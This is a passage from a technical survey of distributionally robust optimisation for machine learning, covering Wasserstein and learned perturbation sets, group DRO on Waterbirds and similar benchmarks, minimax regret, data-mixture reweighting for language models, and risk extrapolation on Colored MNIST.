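where $\pi$ ranges over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. For $p=1$ this is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan. As $p$ grows, the longest moves count for more, and $W_\infty$ is the greatest distance that any probability has to move. The definition involves no ratio of densities, so a Wasserstein ball can contain inputs that never occur in training.

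The $W_\infty$ ball has a direct link to adversarial examples. Suppose the adversary can move inputs but each input keeps its label.

1. If $Q$ is within distance $r$ of $P$, some plan moves every input by at most $r$. The loss where an input ends up cannot exceed the largest loss within $r$ of where it started.
2. The adversary can achieve this largest loss for every input at once by moving each one to its worst nearby point. No input moves more than $r$, so the resulting distribution is in the ball.

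The worst-case risk over the ball is therefore the average of the worst losses around each input:

$$\max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the objective of adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples. For each training example, the algorithm takes several small steps to find a change $\delta$ that increases the loss, then updates the model to reduce the loss on the altered input.

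For smaller $p$, all the inputs share one budget. If the $W_1$ radius is 0.1, the adversary can move every input by 0.1, or a tenth of them by 1 and the rest not at all. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, use a known reformulation that replaces the budget with a price. For training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, a loss $h(z)$ and a radius $\alpha$, the worst-case risk is

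$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\alpha^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big[h(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary again moves each example separately, but it now maximises the loss minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance moved to the power $p$. Adding $\lambda\alpha^p$ to the average of this penalised loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over the ball, because the average penalty for any distribution in the ball is at most $\lambda\alpha^p$. Under a condition on how fast the loss grows, the smallest such bound is exact.

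Two classifiers with the same training error can have different worst-case errors over a Wasserstein ball, but not over an f-divergence ball. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on $P$. A tenth of the inputs are 0.2 from the first classifier's decision boundary and the rest are far away, while every input is at least 1 from the second classifier's boundary. With a $W_1$ radius of 0.01, the adversary can move inputs across the boundary to raise the error rate to 5% for the first classifier, but to at most 1% for the second. The objective therefore favours the second classifier, whose boundary is farther from the nearest inputs.

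For some losses, however, a Wasserstein ball doesn't change the solution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the newsvendor problem, where the $W_1$ objective leads to the same order as ordinary training. Each unit of unmet demand costs the same, however much the newsvendor has ordered. If unmet demand costs more than unsold stock and demand has no upper limit, the adversary does best by making demand extremely high in a small share of cases, which adds the same amount to the expected cost of every order.

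When the radius $\alpha$ is small, the worst-case risk is roughly the ordinary risk plus a penalty of $\alpha$ times an average gradient size. This is because moving a data point a short distance changes a smooth loss by at most about that distance times the size of the loss's gradient. Kwon and colleagues prove this approximation for bounded data and smooth losses. Their method, which minimises the approximation, was significantly more accurate than the baselines on contaminated images.

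Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove that a model whose loss changes little around its training inputs has bounded risk throughout a Wasserstein ball. The bound is too weak to certify an image classifier because one of its terms grows exponentially as the radius shrinks relative to the spread of the data. For images described by 3,072 numbers, the bound would require more than 100 billion examples even at a generous ratio of radius to spread. The experiments are stronger evidence, since adversarial training improved results on corrupted versions of two standard image datasets and on several language tasks with shifted test data.

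A small norm ball leaves out many ordinary shifts. Yi and colleagues say that their bounds do not apply to ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, because most pixels differ from those in a photograph. Even mild changes can fall outside a small ball. In a 32 by 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, raising every value by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5 in Euclidean distance, slightly more than changing ten pixels from black to white. A radius large enough to include the brighter image therefore also lets the adversary rewrite any ten pixels, which in a small picture could be enough to change what it shows. The model would then have to keep the old label for a different object. A ball can therefore include images whose label should change while still excluding ordinary shifts, and adjusting the radius reduces one problem only by worsening the other.

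### Transformations learned from data

People can often produce examples of a shift that they cannot describe with a formula. For example, they can easily photograph a room under several lamps, even though it is hard to write an equation for all the ways lighting can change a picture. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the perturbation set from such examples, given as pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an altered version of $x$.

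They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. An encoder looks at both images and summarises the difference between them in a short list of numbers, called a code. A decoder receives the original image and the code, and tries to reproduce the altered image. A third network, the prior, predicts from the original alone which codes are likely. Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises codes that the prior considers unlikely. The learned perturbation set for an image is

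$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\},$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $z$ is the code, measured relative to the prior's prediction. This is still a ball, but its points are codes for realistic changes instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. An adversary can search it with the same methods that adversarial training uses on pixels.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. The "necessary subset" test checks whether some code in the ball comes close to reproducing a real altered image. The "sufficient likelihood" test checks whether real altered images are probable when codes are drawn at random. Both can be measured on pairs not used to train the autoencoder, and they prove that good performance on the autoencoder's training objective implies good results on both tests. The necessary subset test alone does not detect a set that is too broad, because a set containing every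 possible image would pass it. The sufficient likelihood test offers some protection, since such a set would spread its probability over so many images that each would be improbable.

For common image corruptions such as fog and blur, the mean squared error was 0.005 with the best code and 0.029 with random codes. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers on the learned set. They trained on twelve corruptions and kept three others for testing. The worst-case figures in the table are for an adversary that searches the learned set within a radius that covers the codes of three quarters of the real corruptions.

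| Training method | Clean images | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, pixel ball (Euclidean) | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

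The worst-case column favours methods trained on the learned set, because the test uses the same set. The new corruptions are a fairer comparison, and there training on the learned set scored about five points higher than training on the real corrupted images used to learn it. Training on random samples from the set worked almost as well as adversarial training, except in the worst case. The three new corruptions were of the same general types as the twelve known ones (weather, blur and digital effects), so the results are only weak evidence of performance under quite different shifts.

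The results for lighting were less favourable. Wong and Kolter trained models to label the materials in pictures of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting the decoder could generate within the largest radius. But it lowered accuracy under real changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

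#### Learning from domains without pairs

Most developers do not have pairs. A hospital does not usually send its tissue samples to another hospital for a second photograph. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, therefore learn the transformations from unpaired images in several training domains. They assume that a function $G(x,e)$ turns an underlying input $x$ into the version that domain $e$ would produce, and that the relation of label to input stays the same. In their main example, the same cells look different at each hospital because of staining and lighting, but whether they are cancerous does not depend on the hospital. The worst-case objective becomes

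$$\min_f\;\max_e\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(G(X,e)),Y)\big].$$

Robey and colleagues then consider only predictors that give the same answer for every version of an input, so that $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for all $e$. Such a predictor has the same risk in every domain, so the maximum over domains is no longer needed and the problem becomes minimising the ordinary risk subject to this constraint.

The constraint can reduce accuracy on easier domains. Suppose the set includes a broken camera that produces only black images. A predictor that satisfies the constraint must give every image the same answer it gives a black one, so it ignores its input. A predictor without the constraint could have the same worst-case risk, with the broken camera as its worst case, and still do well on all the other domains.

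Nobody knows $G$ for real images, so Robey and colleagues approximate it with MUNIT, an image-translation network. MUNIT separates an image into its content and a code for its style, and can then combine the content with a new style. The classifier trains on each image together with a version in a random style. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for giving the two versions different predictions. The algorithm increases the penalty's weight when the average difference between predictions is above a chosen margin and reduces it when the difference is below.

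The gains varied widely between datasets. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, average accuracy rose from 73.3% with ERM to 94.8%. The images differ in stain and brightness between hospitals, and MUNIT can change both. On FMoW, a set of aerial images, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6%, but accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

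The method also worked on a dataset that violates its assumptions. In ColoredMNIST, the colours of handwritten digits predict the label better than their shapes do, but the relation between colour and label reverses in one domain. The label influences the colour, so this is concept shift. Average accuracy rose from 36.7% to 68.5%, out of a best possible 75%. The network had learned to turn a red 5 into a green 5, and requiring the same prediction for both removes colour as a clue. Adding the transformed images to the training data gave only 48.3%, and a penalty with a fixed weight gave 58.1%, so much of the gain came from enforcing the constraint.

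Robey and colleagues checked the transformations mainly by looking at samples and comparing the method with standard image alterations, which gave lower accuracy on Camelyon17. Without paired images, they could not measure whether $G$ reproduces what another hospital's equipment would have recorded. They acknowledge that the network cannot be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains. It learns how the training domains differ from one another, and the developer has to assume that new domains will differ in similar ways.

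### Choosing the radius and the shape

One training distribution contains no information about how far the test distribution will be from it, so that distance has to come from another source. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) gives a guarantee for the $W_1$ ball in which the radius is the distance between the training and test distributions, plus an allowance for the finite sample. More data reduce only the allowance, and slowly. For data with ten dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples.

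Many earlier guarantees let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows. Li and colleagues point out that a shrinking ball protects against overfitting but not against a lasting shift. They bound the excess risk on a particular test distribution $P_T$ instead:

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;L\cdot\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{F}}W_1(Q,P_T)\;+\;C(r)\;+\;\text{a term that does not depend on } r.$$

The first term is the distance from the ball to the test distribution, multiplied by a limit $L$ on how steep the loss is. If the test distribution is 0.5 from the centre and the radius is 0.2, this distance is 0.3, and it falls to zero when the radius reaches 0.5. The second term is the added loss from guarding against the worst distribution in the ball, and it grows with the radius. Increasing the radius beyond 0.5 therefore only makes the bound worse, since the ball already contains the test distribution.

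Even a ball with the correct radius may not help, because the real shift may not be in the direction the adversary would choose. Li and colleagues simulated a shop that sells two products, where running out of the second is more expensive. The robust solution ordered more of the second product, which reduced costs when demand rose mainly for that product. When demand rose mainly for the first product, it performed about as well as ordinary training at small radii and got worse as the radius grew. In a simulation with ten stores and cheap advance orders, a radius well above the true shift made the robust method substantially more expensive than ordinary training.

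Recent methods use past data to set the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error from current conditions, so that the ball is larger when forecasts are less reliable. It also penalises size to keep the radius from growing unnecessarily. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recomputes the robust decision at each candidate radius and checks how often the cost on batches of data stays within the calculated worst case. According to the paper, this is weaker than showing that the ball contains the true distribution. Both methods can adapt to the kinds of error in their data, but a new kind of shift could fall outside the ball.

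Other work changes the shape of the perturbation set. A single radius treats all features alike, although a patient's recorded income may change far more between hospitals than their height. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives each feature its own penalty for movement, based on an estimate of how likely it is to shift. If a numerical feature has a 90% chance of shifting by no more than 2 units, the penalty is about 1.15 per unit. If the same chance applies to 10 units, the penalty is 0.23, so the adversary can move that feature five times as far for the same total penalty. The estimates come from domain knowledge, and the method still performed well in tests where they were imprecise. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) similarly replaces the single radius with a list of local ones. *Robust Predictive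 Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds the set from the covariate and concept shifts that the developer expects in the task, instead of using a ball.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) also uses a learned set, this time for forecasting. It defines the set with a generative diffusion model and tests it on shifted data about renewable electricity. The average squared error was 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0342 with a Wasserstein ball, 0.0288 with a KL ball and 0.0163 with the diffusion-based set. This is a regression task, so the benefit from the KL ball is consistent with Hu and colleagues' distinction between regression and classification. The results also suggest that distance from the training data only roughly predicts how much a shift increases error. Two of the test sets were almost equally far from the training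 data, at 0.121 and 0.126, but the ordinary model's error was about 50% higher on the second. Part of that gap may arise because the second test set is harder to predict.

### Whether real shifts resemble balls

The most direct evidence comes from tables of census and traffic data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test distributions, and concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of these pairs. They suspect that the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome and differ between places. They expect less concept shift in image and language tasks, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

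An f-divergence ball over inputs and labels can include such shifts, but it also includes many others, and the adversary picks the most harmful one instead of the one that occurs. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including several robust ones, on seven shifts, with more than 86,000 model configurations. They found that the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another, that the robust methods' results varied a great deal with their settings, and that even a small validation set from the test domain was very useful.

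In one case, a missing feature accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. A model trained on data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 had an accuracy of 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a census question about how well the person spoke English changed these figures to 81.8% and 79.7%, removing about four fifths of the drop without using a perturbation set.

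## Mixtures of the training domains

A developer with labelled data from several training domains can define a perturbation set without choosing a radius. The set contains every mixture of those domains:

$$\mathcal{F}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g:\;q_g\ge0,\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Big\}.$$

Here $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the training domains, and $q_g$ is the share of the test data that comes from domain $g$. Minimising the worst-case risk over this set is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The domains can be separate sources, such as hospitals, or groups that the developer makes by dividing one dataset. Hu and colleagues' adversary also reweights whole groups, but a radius limits how far the weights can move from the training proportions. Group DRO has no such limit, so a group that supplies 1% of the training data can make up all of the test data.

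### Why the worst mixture is a single domain

Risk is an expectation, and expectations are linear in the distribution. The risk on a mixture is therefore the weighted average of the risks on its components:

$$R_q(f)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gR_g(f)\;\le\;\max_g R_g(f).$$

The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the domain with the highest risk, so a single training domain is always a worst mixture. The objective simplifies to

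$$\min_f\;\max_{g}\;R_g(f).$$

Suppose a model's error rates at three hospitals are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If half the test scans come from the first hospital, 30% from the second and 20% from the third, the error rate is 0.115. No mixture has a higher error rate than the third hospital's 0.30.

The set is infinite, but its worst-case risk depends on only $m$ numbers, all of which the developer can estimate from labelled data. Arjovsky's distinction between robustness as a goal and robust optimisation as a method does not apply to this perturbation set.

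An adversary that chooses a mixture has far fewer options than one that reweights single examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used a dataset with 4,795 training images in four groups, so the adversary can vary three numbers instead of 4,794. It can still change the distribution a lot, because the smallest group has only 56 images and the adversary can make them about 86 times as common as in training. If it could reweight single images this strongly, it could put all the weight on 56 misclassified images, and any model with an error rate of 2% would have a worst-case error rate of 100%. An adversary that reweights groups has to include a group's correctly classified images along with its errors.

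Group DRO cannot improve on exact ERM in every group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that any predictor whose group risks differ from ERM's does worse than ERM on at least one group. If such a predictor did at least as well as ERM on every group, its average risk would be lower, which is impossible because ERM minimises average risk.

A developer who finds this drawback too serious can combine the two objectives. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which trains language models on the preferences of different groups of people, minimises $1-\chi$ times the average loss plus $\chi$ times the worst group's loss. This is the same as shrinking the perturbation set. With four equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.2$, the smaller set contains only mixtures in which each group makes up between 20% and 40% of the test data.

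### The training algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm updates the model and the adversary's weights in turn. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
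4. Take a gradient step that reduces the model's loss on the example, with a length proportional to $q_g$.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they have more influence on the model. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 1, and $\eta=0.1$. After 20 draws from each group, the ratio of their weights is $e^{0.1\times20\times(2-1)}$, or about 7.4. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. In practice the model improves on the first group, and the ratio stops growing once the losses are equal.

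Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that the expected gap between the worst-case loss of their more gradual version and the optimal worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which excludes neural networks.

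Fixing the group weights in advance would be simpler. If the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. In the cow example, the background and sand classifiers each have a low risk on one kind of picture and a high risk on the other. If the shape classifier has a risk of 0.40 on both, it has the lowest worst-case risk of the three. However, for any fixed weights on grass and beaches, either the background or the sand classifier has a weighted risk of at most 0.325, so weighted training never selects the shape classifier.

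### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training data, 95% of water birds are on water and 95% of land birds are on land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and water birds on land is the group with 56 images. The model receives no group labels at test time. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with averages weighted by the groups' training proportions.

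| Training settings | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best found in a wider search | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With standard settings, both models classified every training image correctly. The training loss was close to zero in every group, so it made little difference which group the adversary chose. Group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The objective concerns true risk, which can be high even when training loss is close to zero, because a model that has memorised 56 pictures of water birds on land may still do badly on new ones.

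Strong regularisation prevents the model from fitting every training image, so the objective determines how the training errors are distributed across groups. Sagawa and colleagues either made the penalty on large parameters 10,000 times its usual size or stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 300. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

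Models also overfit small groups more easily. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Much of the benefit on Waterbirds came simply from giving small groups more weight. Sampling the four groups equally often, without an adversary, gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group. But on MultiNLI, a language task where words such as "never" misleadingly suggest contradiction, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

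Sagawa and colleagues split the validation images equally between backgrounds for each type of bird, which made it easier to choose good settings. They acknowledge that this would be harder with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data.

Group DRO is now a standard baseline, but simpler methods can match it. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), group DRO scored 91.6% on the worst Waterbirds group, and a method that retrains only the network's last layer scored 92.3%. The simpler method, which uses group labels only for validation data, beat group DRO by about 6 and 11 percentage points on the other two datasets.

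### What the set assumes

The guarantee applies only if the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. Suppose the shape of a handwritten digit predicts a two-valued label with an error rate of 25% in every domain. The digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so the agreement is between 80% and 90% in every mixture. A predictor that uses only colour has a worst-case error rate of 20% over these mixtures, so group DRO selects it over one that uses only shape. If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test domain, the colour predictor's error rate there is 90%. Krueger and colleagues extend the perturbation set beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights on the training domains.

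The developer could instead divide the same images into four groups by label and colour. The colour predictor is wrong on every image in the two groups where colour and label disagree, so its worst-case risk is 1. If the shape predictor's errors are unrelated to colour, its risk is 0.25 in all four groups, and group DRO now selects it. Mixtures of these groups include every possible correlation between colour and label. To choose these groups, the developer has to know that this correlation might change.

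The groups do not have to be exactly right. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

Group DRO also assumes the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. The paper's method held up better because its perturbation set allows shifts within groups as well as between them.

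### Learning the groups

Some methods infer the groups, because labelling them takes work and the developer may not know which attributes matter. One of these methods, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model and then a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. However, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists Just Train Twice among the methods that use group labels for validation, so the developer's knowledge of the groups still affects model selection.

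Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe a circular problem: identifying spurious correlations requires suitable domains, but defining suitable domains requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Their method learns a probability distribution $\Pi$ over transformations of the data, such as rotations or changes of style. If $R_\gamma(f)$ is the risk after transformation $\gamma$, their version of group DRO minimises

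$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi}\big[e^{\lambda R_\gamma(f)}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi_0)$$

over both $f$ and $\Pi$. The first term is a smooth substitute for the maximum. It is close to the average risk when $\lambda$ is small, and the hardest transformations dominate it when $\lambda$ is large. The second term keeps $\Pi$ near an initial distribution $\Pi_0$. Without it, training could lower the objective by choosing easy transformations.

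The evidence for an improvement over group DRO is weak. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the adaptive version scored 87.8% on the worst group, compared with 86.0% for group DRO. The group DRO figure is Sagawa and colleagues' result with early stopping, and their best settings reached 91.4%. With the smaller ResNet-18, both versions scored 78.0%.

Matymov and colleagues also prove a guarantee for distributions of transformations near the learned one. A shift with KL divergence $\rho$ from $\Pi$ adds at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ to the average risk, plus an allowance for the finite sample. If $\Pi$ gives four transformations equal probability and the test domain uses only one, $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ is 0.83, where the highest possible risk is 1, so the bound is of little use. The developer also has to choose the family of transformations, and learning a distribution over rotations would not prepare a model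 for new backgrounds.

### Noisy domains and worst-case regret

The domain with the highest risk may be one where no predictor can do well, like the night-time pictures in the cow example. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give an example in which the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. In the constant domain, the number is always 0.1. In the noisy domain, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best guess, 0.5, has a risk of 0.25. Suppose the only guesses available are 0.3 and 0.6.

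| Guess | Risk, constant domain | Risk, noisy domain | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Regret, or excess risk, is a predictor's risk on a domain minus the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves there. Minimising the largest regret gives a guess of 0.3, whereas group DRO chooses 0.6. Compared with 0.3, a guess of 0.6 lowers the risk in the noisy domain by 0.03 but raises it in the constant domain by 0.21. If every guess were available, group DRO would choose 0.5, and the constant domain would have no influence on that choice. Minimising the largest regret would still give 0.3, which is halfway between the two domains' means.

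Agarwal and Zhang therefore propose the objective

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\Big[R_g(f)-\inf_{f'}R_g(f')\Big].$$

A bound on the regret in every training domain also holds for every mixture of those domains. No single predictor can have a lower risk on a mixture than using the best predictor for each component. The regret on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the regrets on its components, which is at most the largest of them.

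Subtracting a baseline can also lead to a worse choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, with a number filled in here, predictor A has risks of 0 and 1 on two domains, B has 0.50 and 0.90, and C has 0.51 and 0.40. Group DRO selects C. Because A makes the baseline 0 on the first domain, the largest regret is 0.50 for B and 0.51 for C, so minimising the largest regret selects B. B's risk is only 0.01 lower than C's on the first domain, but 0.50 higher on the second.

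The developer also has to estimate the baselines. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes Agarwal and Zhang's method, which fits a separate model to each domain and subtracts that model's loss, so it requires an extra training run for every domain. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides a more efficient algorithm for convex problems. If a neural network can memorise random labels, its lowest training loss is near zero even in a noisy domain. Subtracting that loss changes almost nothing, so the baseline has to come from held-out data or a regularised model.

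Group DRO can do worse than ordinary training when losses aren't comparable across groups. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognition models on several languages and treated each language as a group. The usual loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, and varies with the language and the recording conditions. If one language's loss is always highest, group DRO gives that language more weight at every update, until the others have almost none. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased the worst language's error rate in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

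Bartelds and colleagues considered the baselines too hard to estimate for speech. They instead compared batches with similar total durations and made weight increases smaller for languages that already had large weights. These changes reduced the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings, by up to 47.1% relative to ordinary training.

### Uses in language-model training

Some sources of text are also harder to predict than others, so *DoReMi* (2023) uses excess loss to decide how much of each source to include in a language model's training data. It trains a small reference model, then runs group DRO on another small model, measuring each source's loss relative to the reference. The average group weights from this run become the data proportions for a larger model. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the weights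 can oscillate so much that settling takes a large part of the training corpus. The choice of groups also matters. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) cites experiments in which dividing text in new ways gave better models than dividing it by source.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate three specialist models, for mathematics, code and following instructions. When group DRO used raw losses, it eventually gave the whole training budget to code, although instruction following had slipped furthest from its best level. Their method instead compares each domain's current loss with the lowest it has reached, and limits the influence of noise and sudden spikes. The model trained this way scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, compared with 23.9% for group DRO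 with losses scaled by their initial levels. Without the comparison to each domain's best level, the score was still 26.2%, so most of the gain came from the other changes. The comparison also misses domains that the model has never learned well, because they show no decline from their best level.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematics problems into groups by how often the model currently solves them, and updates the groups during training. Compared with a standard method, reweighting these groups raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9% to 13% for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Because the groups depend on the model's current performance and the result measures overall accuracy, this is evidence for a better training schedule, not for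 robustness to a new domain.

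## Extrapolating beyond the training domains

In the digit example, group DRO selects the colour predictor because colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in every mixture of the training domains. But the agreement varies between the training domains, and Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use that variation to build a larger perturbation set. Their method, Risk Extrapolation (REx), assumes that test domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from one another, but possibly by more. If the agreement falls from 90% to 80% between two training domains, it may fall to 70% or even 10% in a third domain.

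### Negative weights

REx lets the weights on the $m$ training domains be as low as $\lambda_{\min}$, which can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Such a weighted sum is called an affine combination. With two domains, weights of 2 and −1 give $2P_1-P_2 = P_1+(P_1-P_2)$, which adds the change from the second domain to the first onto the first domain again.

The minimax form of the method, MM-REx, minimises the worst affine combination of the training risks:

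$$\min_f\;\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_eR_e(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e=1,\;\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}.$$

The adversary has to give every domain at least $\lambda_{\min}$, which accounts for $m\lambda_{\min}$ of the total weight. It does most harm by giving all the rest, $1-m\lambda_{\min}$, to the domain with the highest risk. The maximum is therefore

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f).$$

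With three domains and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, for example, the hardest domain has a weight of 3 and the other two have −1 each.

If $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$, the adversary has no choice, and the objective is the average of the training risks. This is the same as ERM when the domains are equally large. If $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the objective is group DRO. For negative values, rearranging the formula shows what changes:

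$$\max_eR_e(f)+|\lambda_{\min}|\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{e'}R_{e'}(f)-R_e(f)\Big).$$

The second term penalises every gap between a domain's risk and the highest risk. Raising the risk on the easiest domains can therefore improve the MM-REx objective. Under MM-REx, a predictor can score better than one with lower risk in every training domain, which cannot happen under ERM or group DRO.

As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the penalty for any gap between the training risks grows without bound, so only predictors with equal risks in all the training domains remain candidates. A coin toss is one of these, since its error rate is 1/2 everywhere. In the limit, REx selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal.

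### Working through Colored MNIST

The digit example comes from Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and others made to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, set out how to construct it:

1. Label each handwritten digit 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
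2. Reverse a random 25% of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits errs a quarter of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green according to its final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the domain.

That probability, which is also the colour predictor's error rate, is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. The shape predictor's error rate is 0.25 in all three. The table shows the MM-REx objective for each predictor, calculated using the weights that are worst for the colour predictor.

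| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Weights on the 0.2 and 0.1 domains | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (average risk) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0 (group DRO) | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
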